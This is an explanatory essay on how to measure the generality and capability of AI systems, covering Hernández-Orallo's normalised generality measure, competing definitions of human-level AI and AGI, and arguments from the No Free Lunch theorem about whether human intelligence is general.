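The variation in an agent's scores from task to task can be a misleading measure of its generality. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary agents that both average 0.625 on six tasks. The first has some success on every task, while the second fails two of them completely, so the first looks more general because its scores have a lower variance (0.016 against 0.203). But the second agent does consistently well on easy questions and fails on hard ones, while the first gets every question in one domain wrong, including the easy ones. The way the examiner grouped the questions into tasks hid this failure.

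### A worked example

Take a test with ten domains and difficulties from 0 to 10, and the same number of tasks in each domain at every level.

A childlike machine solves every task up to difficulty 3 and none harder. Its capability is 3 and its moment is 4.5, so its spread is √(9 − 9) = 0. A specialist solves every task in six domains, however hard, and none in the other four. Its success rate is 0.6 at every difficulty, which gives it a capability of 6, a moment of 30 and a spread of √(60 − 36), or about 4.9. An idealised human solves every task up to difficulty 7 and none harder, and has a capability of 7 and a spread of 0.

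The same table can include a jagged machine, which solves everything up to difficulty 3 in all ten domains and everything up to difficulty 10 in five of them. Its capability is 6.5 and its moment is 27.25, so its spread is √(54.5 − 42.25) = 3.5.

Raw spread is hard to compare between agents, because a very weak or very strong agent has little room to scatter its successes. On this test the spread can reach about 7.1 for an agent with a capability of 5, but only about 4.2 for one with a capability of 1. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore compare the squared spread with that of an agent that does equally well at every difficulty, which is *C*(*q* − *C*) on a test with a top difficulty of *q*. Their normalised measure simplifies to

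*r* = 1 − *S*² / (*C*(*q* − *C*))

followed by taking the square root of *r*'s size and restoring its sign. (The published formula needs this handling of the sign, because it otherwise takes the square root of a negative number for general agents.) The result is 1 for a clean step, 0 for a flat curve and −1 for an agent that solves only the hardest tasks.

| Agent | Capability | Spread | Normalised generality |
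|---|---|---|---|
| Childlike machine | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Six-domain specialist | 6 | 4.9 | 0 |
| Jagged machine | 6.5 | 3.5 | 0.68 |
| Idealised human | 7 | 0 | 1 |

The childlike machine is exactly as general as the human but less than half as capable. The specialist is twice as capable as the childlike machine but much less general. Judged by average score alone, the specialist, at 60%, would look nearly human. The example shows that a weak general agent can be defined precisely and without contradiction, but not that one exists, because the definitions were designed to let generality and capability vary separately.

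Generality also makes an agent more predictable. If two agents are fully general, the more capable one solves everything the other solves, so the human can do whatever the childlike machine can. No such inference is possible for the jagged machine, which beats the human in five domains and loses in the other five.

The score doesn't show how an agent's failures are spread across domains. An agent that solved a random 60% of the tasks in every domain would have the same flat curve as the specialist, which fails in four domains, and therefore the same normalised generality of 0. Only a breakdown by domain would distinguish the two.

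Small changes to the formula can also make its results misleading. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that researchers should evaluate AI systems by their generality instead of a supposed underlying intelligence. It rightly points out that two systems with the same average can have very different curves. But it defines spread as the variance around the average difficulty of the tasks solved, so a clean step no longer scores zero. Under this formula the childlike machine has a spread of 1.5 and the human about 5.3, so the human counts as less general because it solves more tasks. A machine that solved only tasks between difficulties 7 and 10 would also have a spread of 1.5, even though it failed every easier task.

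Weak generalists may exist for a practical reason. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argue that an animal with limited brain tissue does better if it can handle two undemanding situations than one demanding one, provided all three are equally common and equally rewarding. Easy tasks require fewer resources, so an agent with fixed resources succeeds most often by covering them first. In real environments, though, some situations are often more common or more rewarding than others. An anteater, for example, deals with ants so often that it may do best by devoting its limited brain tissue to them.

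### What the tests found

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied their measures to several sets of results to see whether capability and generality vary separately in real agents. They also wanted to revisit the psychologist Charles Spearman's proposal that the g factor is weaker in more able groups. If this held for the new measures, generality would fall as capability rose. Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, had already asked the parallel question of whether the best-performing AI methods are also the most general.

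In one test, 496 people each attempted 23 mazes, looking for a route that collected as many yellow dots as possible. A maze's difficulty depended on features such as its size, the density of the dots and the number of steps. The correlation between capability and normalised generality was 0.03, so more capable people were hardly any more consistent. The average generality was 0.31, and about 13% of the participants scored below zero because they tended to do worse on easier mazes. No single factor explained more than about 12% of the variation in the results, so the group showed no strong g, even though some individuals were very general.

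The letter-series test had 35 puzzles in which the solver gives the next letter in a pattern or fills in a missing one. Among 48 people, the correlation between capability and generality was 0.36, so more capable people tended to be more general. Adding 12 computer programs lowered the correlation to 0.32. Two of these programs, which looked for arithmetic progressions in the alphabet, were highly capable but less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series of that type but failed on simple series of other types.

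The third set of results came from an earlier study in which people, macaques and six kinds of neural network had to recognise objects in distorted pictures. The correlation between generality and capability was 0.92, but it was based on only eight data points, because the figures pooled 1,472 people into one group and five macaques into another. The pictures also covered a narrow range of difficulty. The researchers warned that this might itself have produced the correlation, since the scores of a group that did well across the range would drop steeply at its end, making the group look general. The more robust finding is that people and macaques did consistently well on the least distorted pictures, while none of the networks did.

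Together, these results are good evidence against a general rule that more ability means less breadth. They are weaker evidence about AGI, because each test used only one kind of task. A person who solves every easy maze and no hard ones has perfect generality in this sense, but might be unable to learn bookkeeping or German grammar.

The researchers also analysed a broader collection of results, from 23 AI systems and a human reference on 45 Atari video games. The correlation was −0.01 when they judged each system against the human player, and −0.17 when they derived difficulty from the rankings. Video games vary more than mazes do, but are still a small part of what people can learn. All these experiments measured skills that the agents already had. AGI usually implies the ability to learn new ones, which the researchers left for later work. They noted that including learning would complicate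 the difficulty scale, because some skills depend on others. For example, an animal can't learn to find food before it can recognise food.

### The need for a floor of capability

A stone solves no tasks at any difficulty, so its capability, moment and spread are all zero. Generality is one divided by spread, which makes the stone as general as the idealised human. The normalised version avoids this result only because the formula becomes zero divided by zero, which is undefined. A machine with a capability of 0.1, which could do only the most trivial tasks in each domain, would still get a perfect normalised score of 1.

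Any measure of breadth that fully ignores strength must allow breadth with almost no strength. "General intelligence" therefore has to mean a high degree of generality together with some minimum capability. The formulas don't determine that minimum, so it has to be chosen separately. If it is set at 2, the childlike machine in the example is a general intelligence. If it is set at 7, only agents that match the human qualify, and a below-human general intelligence becomes impossible by definition.

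If "general" is meant to mark the gap between people and chimpanzees, the floor on ability should exclude an agent that can only repeat trivial actions. A floor at the adult human level excludes much more, including most children. A floor based on what a system can learn, such as an unfamiliar skill from a few simple lessons, would be closer to how most people use the term than one based on a fixed test score.

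A definition would also have to specify how much generality is enough, since no real agent produces a perfect step. Morris and colleagues' *Levels of AGI* framework avoids this question by classing systems as either narrow or general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), this led Kasirzadeh and Gabriel to propose five grades of breadth instead.

### How the choice of tasks and difficulty changes the result

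If the examiner in the worked example removed the four domains in which the specialist fails, the specialist would solve everything on the test and its spread would fall from 4.9 to 0. Adding ten domains that people can't manage at all, such as sensing magnetic fields, would make the idealised human score as less general, with a capability of 3.5 and a normalised generality of 0.68, the same as the jagged machine. Because the choice of tasks can change a generality score without any change in the agent, the score is meaningful only alongside a description of the tasks, and anyone who calls a system general without qualification has to defend that choice too.

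Generality also depends on how difficulty is measured. A program that succeeds on every task up to some difficulty and fails on every harder one has perfect generality, and stretching or squeezing the difficulty scale doesn't change that as long as the tasks stay in the same order. Reordering the tasks can change the results. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species by the size of their petals and sepals. When they scored a flower's difficulty by how many of its ten closest matches belonged to another species, capability and generality had a correlation of −0.32. When they scored the same flowers by the number of questions a decision tree needed to classify them, the correlation for the same programs was 0.11.

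A low generality score can also mean that the examiner misunderstood what makes the task hard. In another of the experiments, ten rats had to tell a new smell from as many as 71 they had smelled before. Their average generality was only 0.28, because their success depended little on the number of smells. The rats may have been good with some smells and bad with others, or the number of smells may not be what strains a rat's memory. The score alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) similarly criticizes item response theory, a standard way of fitting such curves, because it also needs some notion of difficulty.

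Using human results to rank the tasks would be convenient, but it would build human strengths into the scale. Long multiplication would count as hard and recognising a friend's face as easy, so a calculator would look odd for reasons that have as much to do with us as with it. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, tries to avoid this by measuring difficulty in bits. The test consists of series such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia", which continues clockwise round the Mediterranean. A small language model acts as the reference machine, and the difficulty of a series is the smallest value, over all the hints that let this model continue it correctly, of

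−log₂(probability of the hint) + log₂(number of tokens processed)

The probability is the one the model assigns to the hint after seeing the start of the series, and tokens are the fragments of text it works through. A series is easy if a short, obvious hint is enough and the model needs little working to use it. In practice, the search may miss the best hint, so the figure is an upper estimate.

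The procedure generated 151 series, and 51 of them passed all its checks with the language model Qwen3-14B as the reference machine. Twelve other language models then took the test, and the correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79, which is strong for a scale that uses no human or AI scores. But the scale still depends on the choice of reference machine, which is a milder version of the problem with universal intelligence. According to the fitted curve, the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved at least two thirds of the series up to a difficulty of about 129 bits when Qwen3-14B was the reference machine. With the smaller Qwen3-8B as the reference machine, the figure was 194 bits, and only 32 series passed the checks.

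For the same curves, the comparison between models depends on whether spread is absolute or relative. GPT-5.6 Sol's success fell from two thirds to one third as difficulty rose by 61 bits, while the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5's fell by the same amount over 36 bits. In absolute terms, the stronger model declines more gradually and so looks less general. In relative terms, both declines span roughly 40% of the difficulty at the middle of each drop.

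Another approach gives up the single difficulty scale and looks at each ability separately. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, starts with a system's scores in several domains and combines them in ways that penalise weak domains more and more heavily. If there are *n* domains with scores *s*, each combined score is

(Σ *s*^*k* / *n*)^(1/*k*)

When *k* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *k* falls towards −1, a very low score in one domain lowers the result more. Fourati's final score is the average of the results for all values of *k* from −1 to 1. On a set of ten cognitive domains, GPT-5 scored 58% by ordinary average in 2025 but only 24% by this method, mainly because it scored zero for storing long-term memories.

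Under Fourati's method, a machine that scored 30% in each of ten domains would still score 30% overall, while one that scored 100% in six domains and zero in four would fall from an average of 60% to about 16%. The method reflects balance better than an average does, but it still produces a single number, so a score of 30% could come from an evenly weak system or from a much stronger one with a few serious gaps.

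Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, describe an AI system by a profile of separate abilities. They rated the demands of 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, several kinds of knowledge and the ability to work out what other people think. For each of 15 language models, they plotted success against demand on each scale. If a system's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the system will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is too low. The method predicted results on unfamiliar kinds of question better than the alternatives the researchers tried.

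A profile shows directly where a system is weak, so we don't have to infer it from the spread of scores. But to judge whether the system's abilities are even, we need to know whether a 4 for logic is as demanding as a 4 for understanding other people. The most obvious way to align the scales is to ask how many people can reach each level, and that would make human performance part of the measure of breadth.

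## What "human-level" means, and the definitions of AGI that include it

People vary widely in what they can do, and the same person may be excellent at one task and hopeless at another, so "human-level" does not identify a single point on a scale. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, observes that a standard such as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, which tasks or what conditions. Whether a machine meets the standard often depends on how those are specified.

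### Which people, which tasks and at what cost

A machine could be compared with median adults, well-educated adults, experts in each field or the whole of humanity. The choice decides the result for translating Finnish into Portuguese. The median adult can't do it at all, so even a crude phrasebook program does better, while a professional translator is much harder to match. The most demanding comparison is with humanity's combined intellectual capability, because a machine could be a better scientist than any living person and still do less science than all people together. According to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, Bostrom's 2014 book makes this comparison as well as comparisons with individuals.

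The choice of tasks is equally unsettled. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, loosely defines human-level AI as AI that can do approximately everything a human can, then lists ways to make the definition more precise. People usually don't care whether the machine looks like a person. Many care mainly about economically valuable skills, and some only about narrower ones, such as the ability to do AI research.

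The standard of quality is also hard to set. Suppose machines replace every hairdresser by giving slightly worse haircuts at a very low price. If that doesn't count as human-level, AI could take everyone's job without reaching human level. If it does count, "human-level" might just mean producing whatever buyers prefer, which many ordinary machines already do. But requiring AI to replace people completely would be too strict, because a few diners who insisted on human waiters could prevent any machine from qualifying.

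AI Impacts distinguishes human-level AI at any cost from human-level AI at human cost. An AI that did one person's work for ten billion dollars a year would be human-level only in the first sense, and no employer would replace anyone with it. Such a system could still alarm the public or try to acquire resources illegally, but effects on jobs and economic growth depend on human-level AI at human cost. Slowness adds to the cost. An engineer who charges $100 an hour and finishes a job in eight hours costs $800, while a machine that costs $500 an hour and takes ten times as long costs $40,000.

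Comparisons between people and AI systems depend on the tools each can use. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a fair test of a self-driving car would compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative. The human standard then rises as the aids improve. If people could use the system being tested, it could hardly ever outperform them, because they could submit its answers as their own. The software around a model also affects its score. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on one test of unfamiliar problems with neutral software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests.

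### One system on five tasks

Suppose an examiner measures how much acceptable work people and an AI system do in an hour on five office tasks, and sets the median adult's result at 100 for each task.

| Task | Median adult | Best specialist | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up accounts | 100 | 200 | 220 |
| Summarising a report | 100 | 180 | 120 |
| Answering a customer's letter | 100 | 150 | 100 |
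| Finding a mistake in a floor plan | 100 | 170 | 40 |
| Following last week's instructions | 100 | 140 | 20 |

The system's average score is 100, which is exactly human-level. Its worst score is far below human level, and its best, on accounts, is superhuman because it beats even the best specialist. It matches or beats the median adult on three of the five tasks, so it is human-level if the term means as good as a typical person at most tasks. It matches or beats the best specialists on only one task.

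The average also depends on how much each task counts. If following last week's instructions made up half of a job's value and the other tasks an eighth each, the system would score 70. One extreme score can also dominate the average. If the examiner added a sixth task, multiplying long numbers, and the system scored 100,000 on it, the average would jump to 16,750, though the system would be no better at reading floor plans. Judging a system only by its lowest score avoids this problem, but Fourati considers that too crude for most purposes, because improving on any other task wouldn't change the result.

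Many people use "human-level" to mean at least as good as a person at every task. A system that meets this standard will almost certainly be well above it on most tasks. Suppose developers improve the system in the table until its weakest score rises fivefold to 100, and the other four scores grow in proportion, to 1,100, 600, 500 and 200. The system would then follow last week's instructions as well as a median adult and beat the best specialist at the other four tasks.

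The scores need not grow in proportion. If the developers worked only on the two weak abilities and stopped at 100, the system would exceed the median adult on just two tasks. Some tasks also have a ceiling. Most adults recognise every letter of the alphabet, so no machine can do much better. But developers rarely stop improving a useful ability because it has reached the human average, and computers passed people at arithmetic long ago. AI Impacts concludes that the first AI to match people at every skill may seem "very super-human" rather than "human-level". It also warns that predictions about human-level AI may come true before any system strictly qualifies. For example, the system in the table could already put bookkeepers out of work if someone else kept track of its instructions.

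### Definitions based on work

OpenAI's Charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous" and to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This is stricter than human-level because AGI has to be better than people, not just equal to them, but looser because it can be much worse at a large minority of jobs. If the five tasks in the table were equal shares of all paid work, the system would not qualify as AGI, because it beats the median adult at only two of them and ties on a third.

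Morris and colleagues like the Charter's focus on results, but object that some abilities we associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear economic value. They also think the definition implies that a system must be deployed before it counts, which laws or customs might prevent. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that a test based on paid work treats unpaid work as less valuable. For example, it counts a nanny's work but not the same work done by an unpaid parent. Aguilera Briones adds that the Charter does not specify the occupations, quality, supervision, cost or time involved.

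Small differences in wording can change forecasts a lot. AI Impacts quotes a definition from surveys of AI experts, under which "high-level machine intelligence" exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In survey results that Aguilera Briones cites, the median date was 2047 for this and 2116 for full automation of labour. A machine that did every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, so much of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording of the questions. The surveys predate the AI advances of 2026.

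Profit is an even less direct measure of intelligence. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had treated AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. They reply that the iPhone has generated billions without being generally intelligent. *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that a fixed period has since replaced the AGI trigger in OpenAI's contract, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, now describes AGI as more of a mission or a spiritual concept. Brockman also said of AGI that month, "For me personally, I do think we're there". AGI Society points out that he gave no definition or test that others could use to check his claim.

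### Levels of ability and grades of breadth

Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, replaced the single threshold with a grid. Its columns separate narrow systems from general ones, and its rows compare a system's performance with people's. The grid's examples date from September 2023, so its empty cells don't describe today's systems.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
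|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, an early language program | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes | None yet |

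A general system reaches a level when it performs that well on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on a few. The 2023 chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, so Morris and colleagues called them "Emerging AGI". This definition of AGI includes systems that are general but weaker than skilled people, and it replaces the question of whether ChatGPT was AGI with the more useful question of how good an AGI it was.

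Even Emerging, the lowest level of AI, has a human standard, though. A machine like the childlike one, with broad abilities weaker than an unskilled adult's, would have no obvious place in the grid, because the only level below Emerging is "No AI". This looks more like an oversight than an argument against such machines, since another row would be easy to add.

The upper levels are more demanding than they appear, because the percentiles cover only people who have the skill in question. A test of English writing, for instance, compares the system with fluent, literate adults. If a test covered 100 skills, a person who had learned ten of them and was above the median in each would reach the Competent level on only 10% of the test. A Competent AGI would have to reach it on most of the test, which hardly any individual could do.

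Morris and colleagues leave the list of tasks open and don't specify what share of them a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since people are generally intelligent despite having gaps. They insist on including the ability to learn new skills, because nobody can prepare a system in advance for every possible use.

They also discuss a definition from the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who describes AGI as AI that can "learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". This uses humans to set the range of tasks, but not how well the AI must perform them. A system that learned all the same things as people, but more slowly and less well, could satisfy it. Morris and colleagues match the definition to Competent AGI, which demands more than Shanahan's wording does.

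Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, wanted regulators to be able to make finer distinctions than narrow and general, because a system that works in many fields can cause problems in all of them. Above a zero grade for systems that can't do anything, their scale has five grades:

- **G.1:** one task. AlphaGo plays Go and nothing else.
- **G.2:** a group of closely related tasks. Waymo's self-driving car handles everything involved in driving.
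- **G.3:** several fields that require different cognitive abilities. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both here.
- **G.4:** most fields of human cognitive work.
- **G.5:** every human cognitive task.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give a system separate grades for generality, autonomy, the complexity of the goals it can pursue, and its power to affect the world. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools gets the same grade as ChatGPT-3.5 for generality but higher grades for the other three. They grade a self-driving car as more autonomous than either chatbot but less general. A single scale for how advanced a system is would therefore be misleading.

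The grades still don't fully separate breadth from ability. The lower grades require "mastery", so a program that plays only chess, and plays it badly, doesn't fit any of them. The higher grades require a system to operate "successfully" but don't specify how well it must perform. A below-human general intelligence could reach G.4 if modest success is enough, but not if success means doing as well as a professional.

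### Ten human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They explicitly treat AGI and human-level AI as the same thing, and use tests of human intelligence to make the definition precise. Their framework comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built by analysing which test scores tend to correlate. One version has 16 broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and formed ten abilities from the rest.

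Each ability is worth ten points, and a total of 100 counts as AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe the role of Iran's Guardian Council | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
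| Working memory | Put some nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a picture of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
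| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The total for GPT-5 is one point lower than the average Fourati used. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks rather than set a fixed exam, and anyone can use the best tests available at the time to judge whether a system can do them. This makes it harder for companies to train a model on the answers, and evaluators can also reword the questions. But two careful graders may give the same system different scores.

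The scores are also old. Hendrycks and colleagues' website lists results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still relies on the 2025 scores. The scores show how uneven GPT-5's abilities were, but its 57% is a poor guide to later models.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a total score can hide a serious weakness. A system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia because it stored no long-term memories. They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores. They also warn that developers can use a strong ability to disguise a weak one. For example, a model that can't remember last week's work may seem to remember it if someone pastes the whole record into its prompt. They consider this an inefficient substitute that fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience.

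### Whether humans are a good standard

Humans are the obvious standard because, as Hendrycks and colleagues argue, they are the only existing example of general intelligence. Hardly anyone denies that humans qualify, though people disagree about apes and chatbots. Human abilities also give test designers some reason to include reading and planning but not sensing magnetic fields. Psychologists have also spent more than a century developing tests for people.

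Employers also have a practical reason to compare AI with people, since they want to know whether a machine can do their staff's work and at what price. But this is a reason to compare them job by job rather than against a single human level, because a system with a total of 57% might do all of one person's job and none of another's.

The main objection is that a human standard can end up measuring resemblance to humans. Hendrycks and colleagues do this partly on purpose, because they want to know whether a system has the separate abilities that underlie human thought, not just whether it can get around a missing one. But people often get around missing abilities too. A deaf person can follow a conversation by lip-reading, and someone with a poor memory can keep a diary. It would be odd to call them less generally intelligent for using a different method. Morris and colleagues similarly caution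 that researchers need to check whether tests designed for people suit computers before relying on them.

Some human standards also exclude most humans. Hendrycks and colleagues say a score of 100% represents mastery of all the areas they test, which is much more than having a degree. A blind lawyer would lose most of the 14 points for visual processing and visual working memory, and an expert farmer who never learned to read would lose most of the points for reading, writing and mathematics. Both clearly have general intelligence, so a standard they fail can't be the minimum for it.

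Such a standard could still be useful as a sufficient condition. If a machine mastered all ten abilities, very few people would deny that it was general, even though a machine that mastered only six might be general too. The trouble starts when people treat a high score as necessary, because they then rule out weak general systems by definition. (A more basic objection, which the next section considers, is that human intelligence may not be general in the first place.)

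### Human-level without general

A system might also be human-level without being general. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues read Bostrom as denying that human-level intelligence, or even superintelligence, requires general intelligence. In their account, Bostrom cares whether machines can match what human intelligence achieves, and takes no position on how the abilities that produce those results are structured.

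Bostrom's wording supports only part of this reading. The abstract of *Superintelligence* describes machine brains that surpass human brains "in general intelligence", and Bostrom's definition requires a superintelligence to excel in virtually all domains of interest. The definition is neutral about whether that breadth comes from one general mechanism or many specialised ones.

Specialised mechanisms could be enough if the examiner fixes the list of tasks in advance. A company could own the 10,000 narrow programs that might pass Nilsson's employment test and add a switchboard that sends each request to the right one. It is logically possible for this collection to match people on every listed task.

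But real work often combines several jobs. A hotel manager might have to change tonight's menu because of a guest's allergy, a late delivery and a cook's illness, taken together. With 10,000 programs there are nearly 50 million possible pairs, and many more groups of three, so the company couldn't write a separate program for every combination. The switchboard would have to work out which programs to use and how to combine their answers. The better it became at this, the more it would look like a general intelligence that used the narrow programs as tools.

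New work is an even harder problem for the collection. People can learn an unfamiliar job when it appears, but the company has to wait for someone to write another program. The collection might be human-level on the day of the test and fall behind as new jobs appear. If the test included learning unfamiliar jobs as well as people do, the collection would need a part that could learn almost anything, and that part would make it general.

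So human-level performance on a fixed list of tasks doesn't require generality, while a human-level ability to learn does. Announcements about AI can blur this difference by combining the achievements of several systems. In September 2026, shortly after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society points out that a stronger internal model produced the proposed proof, and that OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and check it. The work is evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do together, but it doesn't show that Astra could have found the proof.

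A standard based on economic value is the easiest for a narrow machine to meet. AI Impacts notes that companies already pay more for some machines than for a person, so by this standard even a microscope might be "super-human". A machine can be worth as much as a worker without being able to plan, learn a second job or understand its purpose. Enough such machines could transform the labour market, so the economic effects that people expect from AGI might arrive without any single system being general.

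## Whether human intelligence is general at all

Definitions of AGI that use human performance as the standard assume that human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former Meta chief AI scientist, rejects that assumption. In a talk covered in Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence*, he said of AGI, "I hate that term," arguing that humans are highly specialised. If he is right, a machine that matched us at every task would be human-level AI without being general.

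### The argument that humans are specialists

Three papers make versions of this argument. Put together, it goes like this:

1. A truly general intelligence could learn anything that any other agent can learn.
2. Machines and animals can do some things that no human can learn to do.
3. So human intelligence is not general.
4. So an AI system with only human abilities would not be general either, and a general one could do things that no human can.

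The first premise and most of the examples for the second come from Yampolskiy's *Human ≠ AGI* (2020). The paper opens with a company that unveils a human-level AI. A customer asks it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise a phone number, and it fails at both. Its makers reply that most people can't do these things either. Narrow AI systems can already estimate what a speaker's face looks like from a voice recording, recover a password from the sound of typing, and predict whether someone smokes from a photograph of the back of their eye. Yampolskiy thinks people are unlikely to be able to learn such skills without computers.

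Yampolskiy concludes that a real AGI would be the same thing as a superintelligence, and that human-level AI would be weaker. If he is right, a general intelligence below the human level is impossible, because it would fail at things humans can learn.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, explain why humans would have such gaps. Natural selection favoured the skills our ancestors needed to survive, such as walking. We therefore find walking easy and chess hard, while the reverse is true for computers, a contrast known as Moravec's paradox. They argue that even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards.

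Carlsen is a poor example, though. Losing to computers shows a limit on how well people can play chess, but not on the range of games they can learn. Echolocation, another of their examples, is closer to a gap in the range of human abilities. Even so, some blind people learn to find their way by the echoes of their own tongue clicks, though much less precisely than bats do.

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) agrees that humans are adapted to a narrow set of circumstances but challenges the first premise, arguing that an agent can be general only relative to a stated set of tasks.

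There is good reason to doubt that anything could satisfy the first premise. Anyone could defeat a program that predicts the next digit in a string of ones and zeros by running it and always writing down the opposite of its prediction. The program would get every digit wrong, while a second program that contains a copy of the first and reverses its answers would get every digit right. The second program can be defeated in the same way, as can any other. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) collects results of this kind, in which every learner fails at some task at which another learner succeeds. So if a general intelligence must be able to learn whatever any other agent can, no computer program is general, and the standard excludes superintelligences as well as humans.

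### The No Free Lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the No Free Lunch theorem, which Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved for search methods in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. A search method checks a finite number of points one at a time, looking for good values. It never checks the same point twice, and it can use all earlier results to choose the next point. A "problem" is one way of assigning a value to every point. Averaged over all possible problems, every method performs equally well, including choosing points at random.

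Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, give the exact statement:

Σ δ(*k*, *c*(*Y*(*f*, *m*, *a*))) = Σ δ(*k*, *c*(*Y*(*f*, *m*, *b*)))

Here *a* and *b* are any two methods and *f* is a problem. *Y*(*f*, *m*, *a*) is the list of values that method *a* finds in its first *m* checks, and *c* is any rule for turning such a list into a score. δ is 1 if that score equals *k* and 0 otherwise, so each side counts how many of all possible problems give its method a score of exactly *k*. The two counts are equal whatever *k*, *m* and *c* are.

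A row of four closed boxes can illustrate this. Each box may contain a coin, so there are 16 possible arrangements. Carl and Dina can each open two boxes, and want to find at least one coin. Carl opens the first and second boxes. Dina also starts with the first, then opens the second if she found a coin and the fourth if she didn't. Both succeed in 12 of the 16 arrangements. Adapting gives Dina no advantage because an empty first box tells her nothing about the others. In the eight arrangements where the first box is empty, the second box contains a coin in four, and the fourth also contains one in four.

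Now suppose that whoever filled the boxes kept the coins together at one end, so that the row changes between coins and empty boxes at most once. Eight arrangements follow this rule. If the first box is empty, the fourth box is now three times as likely as the second to hold a coin, so Dina's method helps.

| Arrangements | Carl succeeds in | Dina succeeds in |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 12 | 12 |
| The 8 that follow the rule | 5 | 7 |
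| The 8 that break it | 7 | 5 |

Dina's advantage in the orderly arrangements exactly matches her disadvantage in the disorderly ones. The two methods tie overall only because every arrangement counts equally, and the theorem depends on this assumption.

Igel and Toussaint describe a sharper version of the theorem. If all the problems in a set are equally likely, all methods tie if and only if the set is "closed under permutation", meaning that shuffling the boxes of any arrangement in the set always gives an arrangement in the set. The orderly set fails this test, because shuffling coin, coin, empty, empty can give coin, empty, coin, empty. By their formula, only 31 of the 65,535 possible sets of the 16 arrangements pass. They also prove that the methods can tie when some problems are likelier than others, but only if any two arrangements with the same number of coins are equally likely,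 which means coins can be rare but can't follow any pattern.

A similar theorem covers learning from examples. According to artint.info's *Limitations*, part of an AI textbook, any two ways of predicting unseen cases beat each other equally often across all the functions that fit the examples. If the first three boxes all contain coins, the fourth may or may not contain one. If both possibilities count equally, predicting a coin is no better than predicting no coin.

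### Whether the theorem applies to our world

Real problems have regularities. Dropped objects will fall tomorrow as they did yesterday, and neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar colours. *What are the no free lunch theorems*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that an AGI only has to do well in our universe.

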